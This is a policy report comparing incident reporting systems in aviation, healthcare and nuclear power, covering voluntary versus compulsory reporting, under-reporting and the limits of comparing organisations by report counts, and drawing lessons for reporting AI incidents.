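For half a century, aviation has collected reports of near misses, which NHTSA declined to collect in 2026. It also uses separate systems for different purposes. Airline crews can report mistakes to a research agency that has no power to punish them, flight recorders supply the counts, and a joint team of airlines and officials agrees on precautions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* explains why such a split is common. People report less to a body that can fine them, so learning from mistakes and holding people to account usually require separate systems.

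| System | What goes in | Who holds it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (US) | Voluntary reports from individuals | NASA | Alerts and a public database without names |
| Regulation 376/2014 (EU) | Compulsory reports, including near misses | Employers, national authorities, an EU repository | Corrective action and national trends |
| Airline programmes (US) | Crew reports and flight recorder data | Each airline | Fixes within the airline |
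| ASIAS (US) | Data from the airline programmes and the regulator | MITRE, a research organisation | Industry-wide rates and studies |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team (US) | Accident findings and ASIAS studies | Government and industry together | Agreed precautions |

### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning on to other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

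The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report anything they think endangered a flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, funds the system, but to keep it independent, NASA runs it and pays for its director (NASA, 2016). The pilots' association AOPA calls this a buffer between the people who report and those who enforce aviation rules.

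NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA processes reports and removes the reporters' identities. Two analysts read each report within five working days and combine reports of the same event into one record. They may phone the reporter with questions, which they couldn't do if reports arrived anonymously. NASA then returns the strip bearing the reporter's name and address, deletes its own copy of those details and destroys the original report. The reports that analysts select for full coding go into a public database.

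The returned strip is the reporter's proof of filing, and it can save a pilot's licence. If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule, it may record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
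- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

Because the promise excludes accidents, it mostly protects people who report close calls. It also covers only the FAA's own penalties, so it doesn't stop a lawsuit.

By the end of 2023, NASA had received more than 2 million reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, but after one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X on a closed piece of pavement and move it closer to the runway so that crews wouldn't mistake the area for a taxiway.

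NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs or whether it is becoming more common. For example, reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) rose from about 400 a month in the early years to 8,841 a month in 2023, while flying became much safer. ASRS can therefore provide scenarios and precautions, but not incident rates for comparison.

### Europe's duty to report and follow up

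The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, engineers, controllers, airport staff and ground handlers to report listed types of event that may pose a significant risk, including near collisions. They normally report to their employer, which informs the national authority or the EU's aviation agency.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
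| Individual reports the event | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Employer passes it on | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Employer sends first analysis and planned action, if it finds a risk | 30 days after the individual's report |
| Employer sends final analysis, where required | In principle, three months after the individual's report |
| Authority copies the report to the EU repository | 30 days after entering it in the national database |

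The employer also has to carry out the fix and monitor whether it works, and the authority can require further action if it doesn't. So the regulation requires evidence of whether a precaution is worth copying, which a crash report alone lacks. Employers must tell their staff what they did about reported problems, partly because people report more when they see results.

Unlike the FAA's, these protections also bind employers. An employer may not penalise staff on the basis of a report, and authorities may not use reports to assign blame. Governments must not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only from a report, though national criminal law can override this. Nobody's name goes into the national database. The protections don't cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and injured people can still sue.

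The regulation's preamble also rules out using the exchanged reports "to establish benchmarks for safety performance", which counts against the hope that compulsory reports will produce comparison rates. The restriction makes sense if a high count mostly reflects staff who report honestly. Countries must still publish yearly trends without naming companies, and airlines can request anonymised information, so they can learn from one another's incidents.

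The European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years and found that it had increased the number and quality of reports. It also found that organisations had trouble applying "just culture", the principle that staff should not be punished for honest mistakes but should be held accountable for gross negligence. The increase in reports does not show that the duty to report prevented accidents.

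### How an airline compares itself with the rest

US airlines get their comparison rates from a different source. They start with two programmes of their own. In one, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report safety problems to their employer and the FAA without fear of reprisal. Its success depends on trust, and American and Delta both once withdrew over concerns that pilots might be punished, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*.

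The other programme, flight operational quality assurance (FOQA), analyses data from the recorders on routine flights. Software can search every recorded flight for the same event, such as an approach that was too fast, whether or not the crew noticed it or wanted to report it. The airline also knows how many flights it searched. FOQA therefore largely avoids incomplete reporting and unknown exposure, the two problems that make reported rates misleading.

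In October 2007 the FAA and the industry began pooling these data in Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Airlines would not have given their recorder data to a regulator without conditions, so MITRE, a federally funded research organisation, holds the data with identifying details removed. A board of government and industry representatives decides which studies to run, according to the ASIAS website. Seven airlines joined at the start, and by September 2020 the pool had data from 41, which flew 99% of US airline operations by the FAA's count.

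That arrangement limits what the FAA's own inspectors can see. The transport department's auditors found that inspectors still had no access to national trends that could have improved their oversight of airlines (DOT OIG, 2021).

ASIAS introduced its first benchmarks in 2010. They let an airline compare its own rate of events such as terrain warnings, which sound when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground, with the combined rate for all participants. The airline can't see any other airline's rate. If it records 3 terrain warnings per 10,000 flights and the combined rate is 2, it then has to find out whether its crews fly differently or it serves more airports near mountains, perhaps by comparing rates at the same airports.

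A small operator gains even more from the pool. At the industry rate in this example, a company with 2,000 flights a year would expect 0.4 warnings a year, so it would learn almost nothing from a year without any. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) cites this shortage of data as a reason to join.

An airline that learns its rate is high still has to work out how to lower it. Twice a year, airlines and officials meet at InfoShare, a closed-door conference where operators present problems and what they did about them. About 800 people attended in one year, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

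Problems that affect the whole industry can go to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which was set up in 1997 and is now part of the wider US Aerospace Safety Team. Its government and industry members agree on "safety enhancements", such as changes to training, equipment or procedures, and then carry them out. An ASIAS study of terrain warnings led to three safety enhancements, the first adopted in 2009.

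The enhancements are voluntary, but inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identified, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. If an airline hasn't, they may watch it more closely. An AI regulator could similarly ask each company what it had done about a known type of incident, even before the regulator had any standards.

### A new approach at Denver

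Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that instructs the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Aircraft approaching Denver's parallel runways 16L and 16R were triggering these instructions. The instructions are automatic, so analysts didn't have to rely on a crew's opinion of how close the other aircraft was.

ASIAS began studying the risk of midair collisions in 2008. In 2022 its analysts supported an FAA and industry team assessing the risk at Denver. The assessment led to a new approach to runway 16R, offset by 3 degrees to reduce conflicts with aircraft heading for 16L. The FAA publicised the change the following year. In its history, ASIAS describes the new approach as the end of a decade-long effort.

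The hazard persisted for ten years, which is a long time given that the aircraft themselves were recording it. But the case has a defined event, a plausible cause and a specific change, which is nearly everything that good practice needs. It still lacks a comparison of collision-avoidance instructions per landing before and after 2022. A clear fall would give other airports with parallel runways a good reason to copy Denver.

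### What the same system missed in Washington

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and found that the data had contained warnings for years. Its chair presented the analysis to Congress in Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

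| Measure near the airport | Period | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports of close calls with helicopters | 2020 to 2024 | 18 a year |
| Collision-avoidance instructions to climb or descend | 2023 to 2025 | 15 a month |
| Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 2021 to 2024 | 390 a month |
| Helicopter on one of two routes within 500 feet of an airplane | 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 a month |

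The last row comes to about 67 encounters a year. The pilots' 18 reports a year would have covered only 27% of these, even if every report had been about an encounter that close. Pilots and controllers also filed reports in other systems, so the overall share may have been higher, but the reports alone were a poor measure of how often aircraft nearly collided.

More reporting might not have prevented the crash, because the FAA already had better data. ASIAS could have used some of this data but wasn't monitoring it. A separate FAA tool automatically flagged 874 events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers didn't classify any of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls at the time. They mostly checked whether someone had broken a rule, and judged each event separately.

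After a near collision in the same area in 2013, controllers proposed moving or closing the helicopter route, but managers higher up in the FAA never did so. Many helicopter operators didn't know they had been triggering airliners' collision alerts. One changed its procedures when it found out, which suggests that telling everyone involved in an incident about it can be an easy and effective way to use a report.

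Comparison may have made matters worse. A speaker at the NTSB's January 2026 board meeting said that FAA managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. Judging an organisation by how many reports it files can discourage reporting.

The NTSB has asked the FAA to define "close proximity encounters" objectively and to publish a database of them. No standard currently defines how close is too close, so analysts struggle to compare airports or follow a trend. Publishing these encounters should do less harm than publishing crew reports, because radar will record the encounters whether or not anyone wants to disclose them.

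### How much safer did it make flying?

The evidence usually cited for the American approach is that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. This before-and-after comparison includes no similar group of airlines that operated without CAST. NHTSA (2016), in a paper on what carmakers could learn from aviation, credits the fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

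Fatal airline accidents are also so rare that the trend in deaths depends heavily on which years are compared. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, deaths fell 87% between 1996 and 2006, from 380 to 50, but rose from 1 to 3 between 1998 and 2008. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) uses a measure that handles crashes of different sizes better because it counts full planeloads. An accident that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and one that kills half counts as 0.5. But the numbers are still small, with 65 accidents adding up to 13.9 planeloads in CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023).

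The result also depends on the measure. AVweb's *Airlines Show Dramatic Safety Improvement* reports that the accident rate of US airlines fell by 65% over ten years, short of the 80% goal the White House set in 1997.

According to *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024), the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has halved roughly every ten years for five decades. On that trend alone, US risk in 2008 would have been 50% of its 1998 level. An 83% fall puts it at 17%, about a third of what the trend predicts. CAST may have contributed substantially to the difference, but new aircraft, new rules and luck may also explain part of it.

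Pooled airline data can account for very little of the 83%, since ASIAS started only in October 2007. CAST first adopted precautions based entirely on ASIAS data, without a prior accident or incident, in 2014. Cases like the terrain warnings and Denver are better evidence for pooling because the data can be traced to decisions, though not yet to fewer deaths.

There is firmer evidence that aviation reporting can capture a high share of incidents, at least for one kind of event. A 2015 study by Dolbeer, cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. At least ten other sources supplemented the main source of reports. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

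Wildlife strikes are close to a best case, however, because they often leave physical evidence and are rarely the pilot's fault. A close call leaves no physical evidence, and the pilot who reports it may be admitting a mistake. Many AI failures are more like close calls, so 91% would be an optimistic assumption for them.

### Would this work for AI?

The airline pool has two advantages that AI lacks. It needed agreements with only 41 airlines to cover nearly all US airline flights, whereas thousands of companies may use one AI model. Airliners of the same type also behave alike, while two companies running the same AI model may see very different behaviour. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that this is because an agent's capability can depend as much on the tools and memory around the model as on the model itself.

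NASA's analysts also have more than 600 years of aviation experience between them, while the investigation of AI incidents is still immature. Aviation has a regulator with decades of authority, the FAA, whose promise of immunity is valuable because the agency could otherwise suspend a pilot's licence. An engineer whose AI agent deletes a database has no such licence to lose, and immunity is no use where there's no safety standard to violate. Companies are more likely to fear lawsuits and lost customers, so a safe harbour for AI reports would have to offer a different protection from the FAA's.

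Supporters of the aviation model reply that other fields have already adapted it, including railways, medicine, firefighting and shipping, according to NASA. The reasoning is that people will generally explain what went wrong if they trust that nobody will identify or punish them, which should be as true of engineers as of pilots.

Incident reporting can also work in a large, fragmented industry. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives the example of pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison centres, laboratories and state governments all contribute information. AI could likewise have separate channels for developers, deployers and users, as long as information is shared between them.

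These replies are convincing for a confidential reporting system like NASA's. Such a system needs a trusted recipient and expert readers, but it can begin without exposure data or a safety standard. The replies are less convincing for an AI version of ASIAS, which would need companies to record the same events in the same way. Agent logs could supply the data, as flight recorders do for airlines. For example, companies could agree to count how many times per thousand tasks an agent deletes live data without a person's approval. Large developers and cloud hosts could start the pool, since each serves many deployers.

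Speed may be the harder problem. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found in 2022 that CAST and ASIAS were invaluable for managing present hazards but might not suit hazards that are still unknown or rare. Changing the approach at Denver took ten years, but the runways stayed in the same place throughout. AI developers replace their models far more often, so pooled AI reports would have to lead to precautions within months.

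## Hospitals and medical devices: why report counts mislead

An airline can search flight recorder data from every flight for fast landing approaches, but a hospital usually learns of a drug error or a fall from a written report by someone on the ward. England's public hospitals have sent such reports to a national system for more than twenty years, and the government has published rates for individual hospitals. The results suggest that counting reports is a poor way to compare organisations.

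### Two million reports a year

The National Health Service (NHS), which runs most healthcare in England, opened its National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) in late 2003. Staff could report anything unintended or unexpected that had harmed a patient or could have done so. NHS England's *NRLS official statistics publications* (2021) lists examples including a cut on the wrong limb, a syringe pump set so high that it suppressed a patient's breathing, and a severe allergic reaction to a medicine. Such a reaction may be nobody's fault, so filing a report didn't amount to admitting a mistake.

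Staff filled in a form at their own hospital, which analysed and anonymised the reports, then uploaded them in batches. According to *Patient Safety Incidents Involving Sick Children in Primary Care*, the form had fixed fields, such as the patient's age and the degree of harm, and three open questions about what happened, why the reporter thought it happened, and how it could have been prevented. National clinicians read every report of severe harm or death, and the NHS used the reports to write safety alerts for all hospitals.

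Reporting was voluntary, with one main exception. Since April 2010, hospitals have had to notify the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates healthcare in England, of certain deaths and some other incidents, and they did so through the NRLS.

The NRLS received 2,364,869 reports from England in the year to March 2022, according to NHS England's *NRLS organisation patient safety incident reports* (2022). The median report arrived 20 days after the event. The longest recorded delay was 36,974 days, about 101 years, because some reporters had entered impossible dates, such as one in 1917. The statisticians left these errors in because they couldn't know the right dates.

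### A high rate as a good sign

Large hospitals have more incidents than small ones, so the NHS divides a hospital's reports by its bed days, where one bed day is one bed occupied for one day. A hospital with 600 occupied beds has 54,000 bed days in a 90-day quarter, and 2,700 reports would give it a rate of 50 per 1,000 bed days. Statisticians also sorted NHS trusts, the organisations that run the hospitals, into groups such as general, specialist and mental health, so that each trust could compare itself with others that have similar patients.

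The NHS tended to see a high rate of reported incidents as a sign of good reporting rather than of a dangerous hospital. NHS England wrote that a rise in reports "generally reflects an improved reporting culture", and warned against reading a fall as an improvement in safety. The stated aim of one NHS Digital indicator, *Patient safety incidents reported (formerly indicators 5a, 5b and 5.4) (NHSOF 5.6)*, was that reporting should increase.

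In 2014 the government began rating hospitals red, blue or green for open and honest reporting. One of the five criteria was possible under-reporting to the NRLS, according to Wired-Gov's *NHS rated on open and honest reporting culture*. A hospital could therefore lose marks for filing suspiciously few reports. About one in five general hospital trusts received a "poor" rating, according to the government's release of the same title.

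This at least gives managers a reason to welcome reports. But it's still a guess about what a high rate means, and a rating that rewards volume could lead hospitals to file more trivial reports without learning more.

NHS England's *National Reporting and Learning System data principles* (2016), the official rules for using the data, state that the figures reflect reporting culture and can't show whether an organisation is safe or unsafe, or whether a particular safety initiative worked. Training slides from BMJ (2024) call comparisons between organisations unhelpful and suggest that each organisation track its own reporting over time instead.

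### Testing the rates against other measures

Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, checked whether incident reporting rates agreed with anything else known about the hospitals. They obtained 5,879,954 reports from 148 general hospital trusts, covering January 2003 to May 2013. To compare hospitals, they used the 399,751 reports from 2011 and calculated rates per admission rather than per bed day. The median hospital had 5.87 reports per 100 admissions.

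The researchers compared the rates with three kinds of outcome: a mortality index, patients' survey scores and negligence claims. The mortality index divides a hospital's deaths, including those within 30 days of discharge, by the number expected for patients of that age and illness. The researchers also looked at staffing and at employees' answers to the NHS staff survey. The table gives the main correlations, where 1 means that two rankings of the hospitals match perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are exactly opposite.

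| Compared with the hospital's reporting rate | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality index | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Patients' survey score | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Negligence claims per bed | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Nurses per bed | −0.01 | 0.87 |
| Staff say the hospital encourages reporting | 0.26 | under 0.01 |
| Staff say the hospital punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | 0.03 |
| Staff reported an incident in the last month | 0.18 | 0.03 |
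| Staff saw an incident in the last month | 0.09 | 0.29 |

None of the three outcomes was significantly linked to the reporting rate. In the paper's tables, the correlation between reporting and negligence claims was weak, and the link was also not significant in a regression that allowed for other factors. These results don't support the statement in the paper's summary that hospitals with more reports had fewer negligence claims.

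In the last two rows, hospitals with high rates had more staff who said they had reported an incident, but not significantly more who said they had seen one. We would expect this if the rate mostly measures willingness to report. But a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the hospitals' rankings, so a high rate is weak evidence of openness too.

Howell and colleagues concede that the outcome measures behind their null result were crude. They cite research in which the mortality index was only weakly related to the share of deaths that better care could have avoided. Reporting rates might therefore reflect some differences in safety that none of these measures could detect. But with roughly 140 hospitals in the comparison, the true correlation between reporting rate and mortality is unlikely to be stronger than about 0.2 in either direction, which is far too weak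 to justify ranking hospitals by their reporting rates.

Reports of actual harm were slightly more informative than the total number of reports. Hospitals with more clinicians per bed reported less harm, and those with more negligence claims reported more. Howell and colleagues suggest that staff may write up an injury more carefully when they expect the patient to sue. They also ran many tests, and a few will look significant by chance, so these two results still need to be confirmed.

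### What the case notes contained

Reviewers can check a reporting system by reading patients' case notes, where doctors and nurses record complications whether or not anyone files an incident report. Sari and colleagues did this at one NHS hospital in 2007 and, according to Howell and colleagues, found that the reporting system had picked up only 5% of the incidents that harmed patients. In the United States, government inspectors found in 2012 that hospitals' reporting systems captured 14% of the harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. One reason was that staff didn't know which events counted as harm.

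At 5%, a hospital that persuaded its staff to report just one more harmful incident in every twenty would double its rate.

The result also depends on who fills in the forms. In the English data, clinicians' odds of reporting a death were about three times those of other staff, while pharmacies stood out for reporting harmless incidents. Pharmacists routinely check a patient's medicines against earlier prescriptions, so they catch mistakes before the patient takes anything. A hospital that pays for more of this checking will probably file more reports.

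### A new form and a jump in deaths

England has since replaced the NRLS with Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). LFPSE opened in July 2021, and the NRLS closed on 30 June 2024. Hospitals had to upload records to the NRLS in batches, but LFPSE receives each record as staff make it. Patients and members of the public can use it too. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) compares monthly averages from the two systems.

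| Harm to the patient | Old system, per month | New system, per month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3.4% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +29.9% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89.3% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +86.9% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128.0% |

After the switch to a new reporting system, total reports rose by 13%, but reports of fatal incidents more than doubled. NHS England considers a real rise in harm unlikely. Under the old system, hospitals checked the degree of harm before uploading a report. Many people were also unfamiliar with the new form, and staff may have given less priority to recording minor incidents.

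Even comparing an organisation with its own past fails when the reporting form changes. Most organisations kept sending reports to the old system for a while after joining the new one. Analysts could have used this overlap to compare how each system recorded the same event, but nothing links the two sets of records, so they can't easily tell which reports match. An AI regulator will almost certainly revise its form in the first few years. It could avoid this problem by having some deployers file both the old and new versions for a few months under a shared incident number.

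Comparisons between hospitals continue. The government published no official statistics between October 2022 and April 2025, but it now releases them every quarter. In NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026), the rates of general hospital trusts run from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days. Differences in reporting could explain all of this fourteenfold spread. Even if every trust had the same true rate, the spread would appear if the lowest trust reported 5% of its incidents and the highest reported 69%. The release carries the familiar warning that a low rate may not mean a hospital is safe, or a high rate that it is unsafe. *Everything posted by Mark Hughes* lists a further release for April to June 2026.

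The exposure figures are also incomplete and inconsistent. Five trusts had no bed days on record for January to March, so they have no rate. The same release gives ambulance rates per 1,000 contacts in the text but per 100,000 in the chart caption.

Few small organisations record incidents. Contracts require pharmacies and GP practices to connect to the service, but staff choose which events to record unless a patient has died or suffered severe harm. Only 12% of pharmacies and 9% of GP practices recorded any incident in those three months, while all 205 NHS trusts did. Many AI deployers are also small firms, and most of them may report no more than these pharmacies and practices do, even if they must register with a reporting system.

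### One mislabelled patient in Pennsylvania

A 2002 Pennsylvania law requires hospitals to report both "serious events", which kill or unexpectedly injure a patient, and "incidents", which could have injured a patient but didn't. Both kinds of report go to the Patient Safety Authority, a state agency that doesn't regulate hospitals. The health department, which regulates them, receives reports of serious events but not incidents. This split resembles aviation's, except that hospitals must file both kinds of report.

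The authority's analysts read the accounts and publish advice for all hospitals in the state. Their best-known case, from 2005, began with one report. A nurse had put a yellow wristband on a patient. At another hospital where the nurse worked, yellow meant that staff shouldn't draw blood from that arm, but at this one it meant that they shouldn't resuscitate the patient. When the patient's heart stopped, the team nearly didn't attempt resuscitation, but somebody noticed the mistake in time.

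The authority asked other hospitals about their wristbands and found that the same colours meant different things in different places. Hospitals could see that this was worth fixing without knowing how often staff mixed up wristbands. A group in Pennsylvania then agreed on a common set, and hospitals in many other states later standardised theirs.

The same reports are much less useful for measuring the effect of common wristband colours. If reports of mix-ups become rarer, the colours may be working, or staff may have stopped reporting a problem they think is solved. Telling which would take a separate check, such as walking the wards and comparing each patient's wristband with the notes.

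### When a hospital has to report a device

Medical device rules are a possible model for AI laws because they require reports from the organisations that use a device as well as those that make it. In the United States, a hospital that learns a device may have contributed to a death must tell the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, within ten working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is.

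Manufacturers must report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but hospitals don't have to report malfunctions. The FDA puts the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 AI-enabled devices, cleared for sale between 2010 and 2023, with 943 reports in this system. Two of the reports described deaths, 84 described injuries, and 857 (91%) described malfunctions, which hospitals have no duty to report.

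Two products accounted for 63% of the reports. A bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes had 319 reports, mostly for naming the wrong organism, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor had 275. According to the paper, fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure doesn't match the paper's own breakdown, in which the four largest product types add up to only 82%.

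Babic and colleagues avoid calling the two products bad. The database doesn't record how often anyone uses a device, so nobody can calculate a rate, and the two manufacturers may just be unusually diligent about reporting. Many of the glucose monitor reports described mistakes by users, one of whom had used an expired cartridge of test strips. A remote heart monitoring platform had only two reports, which would put it near the bottom of a ranking by count, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

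Much of the basic information was missing, and more often than for devices in general.

| Field | Missing, AI-enabled devices | Missing, devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The paper's counts give 65% for the second row, not 73%, but 65% is still well above 43%.) These gaps matter more for AI than for a hip implant, because a model that works well in one hospital can do badly in another with different patients. If a report doesn't say where the event occurred, the manufacturer can't check whether this happened.

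Some of the fields that reporters did fill in were misleading. In both reports coded as deaths, nothing in the accounts suggested that the glucose monitor had played a part. One injury report involved HeartFlow's analysis of a heart scan, which had wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the error to one of its human analysts. A researcher who used only the coded fields would have blamed devices for both deaths and the injury.

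### Failures that no single patient reveals

Better data entry would fix some of this, but it wouldn't fix the harder problem that the form describes one event at a time, and many AI failures can't be seen in one event. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy. Even with an accurate model, that should happen to one in five such patients, so a single case doesn't show a malfunction. Babic and colleagues then imagine 100 patients who all get the same 80%, when only 30 of them are ill. The model is clearly wrong, but 70 different doctors may each see one healthy patient and not suspect a problem.

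A model can also get worse after a hospital buys it, because the patients or the link between symptoms and disease may change. It may do well on average but badly for one ethnic group. And if doctors find a tool useless and ignore it, they're unlikely to report the problem.

The coding scheme can capture some software problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study, sorted the FDA's reports into 27 broad types of device problem, one of which covers software, including AI. But that category only helps once someone has noticed a fault.

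Recalls also suggest that adverse event reports miss some device problems. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared from 1995 to July 2023, found that 5.8% had been recalled but only 5.2% had any reported adverse event. At least one in ten recalled devices therefore had no such report, so the manufacturer or the FDA presumably found the problem another way.

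Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also send the FDA a quarterly update if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use. The update would include checks on whether the device treats similar patients alike. This would catch only changes the manufacturer knows about, and many are visible only to the hospital, which sees new kinds of patient arrive and later learns who was really ill. To detect failures like the 80% example, the hospital would have to compare the model's predictions with its patients' outcomes. The results would be more useful to other hospitals than a large number of single-event reports.

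### What an incomplete record is still good for

If a regulator ranked AI deployers by how few incidents they reported, the easiest way for a deployer to improve its rank would be to stop reporting. English hospitals where staff expected punishment already reported incidents at lower rates. Marking hospitals down for reporting too few incidents, as England has done, at least avoids that incentive. But a deployer can't learn from either kind of ranking whether its AI systems are safe.

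Incomplete reporting affects the written accounts much less than the counts. In *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England*, Donaldson, Panesar and Darzi (2014) sorted NRLS reports of deaths by what had gone wrong, to find where care could improve. This analysis doesn't need a report of every death, only enough reports for each important problem to appear.

Pooling reports across hospitals makes it likely that someone will report a fault, even when most staff don't report. Suppose 5% of incidents are reported and a certain fault happens once in each of 60 hospitals. Each hospital has a 5% chance of reporting it, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that people notice the fault and that each decides independently whether to report it. An error that nobody recognises, such as the 80% predictions, will go unreported however many hospitals join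 the pool.

One good account of an error by an AI tool that writes up doctors' consultations could help many hospitals. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, described such an error in August 2026 (summarised by Hughes from the Guardian). A scan had found "null demyelination", meaning no nerve damage of the kind that can lead to multiple sclerosis. The AI tool's summary left out "null", and the hospital corrected it only because the patient, who worked for the NHS, questioned it. Any other hospital with such a tool could now check whether it drops negatives, without knowing how many times this has happened elsewhere.

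Howell and colleagues suggest asking staff nationally to report a few tightly defined kinds of incident, and using local systems to find out why things go wrong rather than how often. For AI note-taking, "a missing negative that reached the patient's record" would be narrow enough for most staff to recognise.

A hospital can estimate how often AI-written notes leave out a negative by checking a random sample. If clinicians compare 300 notes with recordings of the consultations and find no missing negative, the true rate is probably below 1% of notes. They can repeat the check after each software update, and the result won't depend on how many staff fill in incident forms.

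## Nuclear plants and toxic releases: private and public comparison of firms

Publishing reporting rates gave English hospitals a reason to file more reports, but the rates showed little about how safe the hospitals were. Two American industries offer better evidence that comparing firms can change what they do. Nuclear operators compare themselves largely in private, through an institute they set up and fund. Factories that handle toxic chemicals must each publish how much they release.

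Nuclear plants already had binding safety standards when their reporting rules took shape. The law on toxic releases is closer to an example of reporting without standards, because it set no limits on releases, although other laws limited some of the same pollution.

### What a nuclear plant has to report

US nuclear plants must send a Licensee Event Report to their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), within 60 days of discovering certain events. The rule dates from 1983, four years after a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The current text, in eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, covers events such as:

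- a shutdown that the plant's licensed operating limits require, and most breaches of those limits;
- the triggering of a listed safety system, by hand or automatically, unless it was part of a planned test or met a few other exceptions;
- anything that could have stopped equipment from shutting the reactor down, cooling it or containing radioactivity;
- a single cause that disables backup equipment in several safety systems at once.

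Most of these events are near misses, and even a safety system that works perfectly triggers a report. The AI Incident Database usually leaves such cases out. For AI agents, the equivalent might be a monitor that blocks a command to delete live data. A busy deployer could have thousands of blocked commands, so it would probably have to count them all and write up only a sample.

A rule on reporting breaches of operating limits is harder to copy, because somebody has to set the limits first. Until then, a regulator could use each deployer's own written limits, but a deployer with vague limits would have fewer breaches to report.

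The report must give the cause of each failure or human error, if known, and how the plant discovered it. It must also say which backup equipment was available, what the plant will do to prevent a repeat, and whether similar events had happened there before. It lists the manufacturer and model number of every failed component, so that another plant with the same pump knows to check it. The report must make sense to a reader who understands nuclear plants but is unfamiliar with this one.

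According to NRC training material, the reporting rules exist partly to help with emergencies and partly to feed operating experience back to the plants. The NRC publishes the event reports, so the nuclear system isn't entirely private.

Plants also have to notify the NRC immediately of some events, but after forty years of experience, it still seems unsettled how much reporting is enough. In 2018 the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), petitioned the NRC to abolish all immediate notifications of nonemergency events. The agency's staff later proposed dropping only those that weren't important to safety, needed no prompt action or duplicated other information. A broader overhaul proposed in September 2026 would update the rules on nonemergency events and reduce routine reporting, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

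### An inspector that the industry pays for

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the country has belonged to it since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). In 2007 it had 27 members, whose dues paid for most of its $81.6 million budget.

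About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people evaluates each plant. Some of them work for other operators, so they know the job and can take ideas back to their own plants. The team watches the control-room crew work through simulator exercises and examines maintenance, engineering, training and management. It judges the plant against objectives that INPO writes with the industry, which often go beyond the NRC's requirements.

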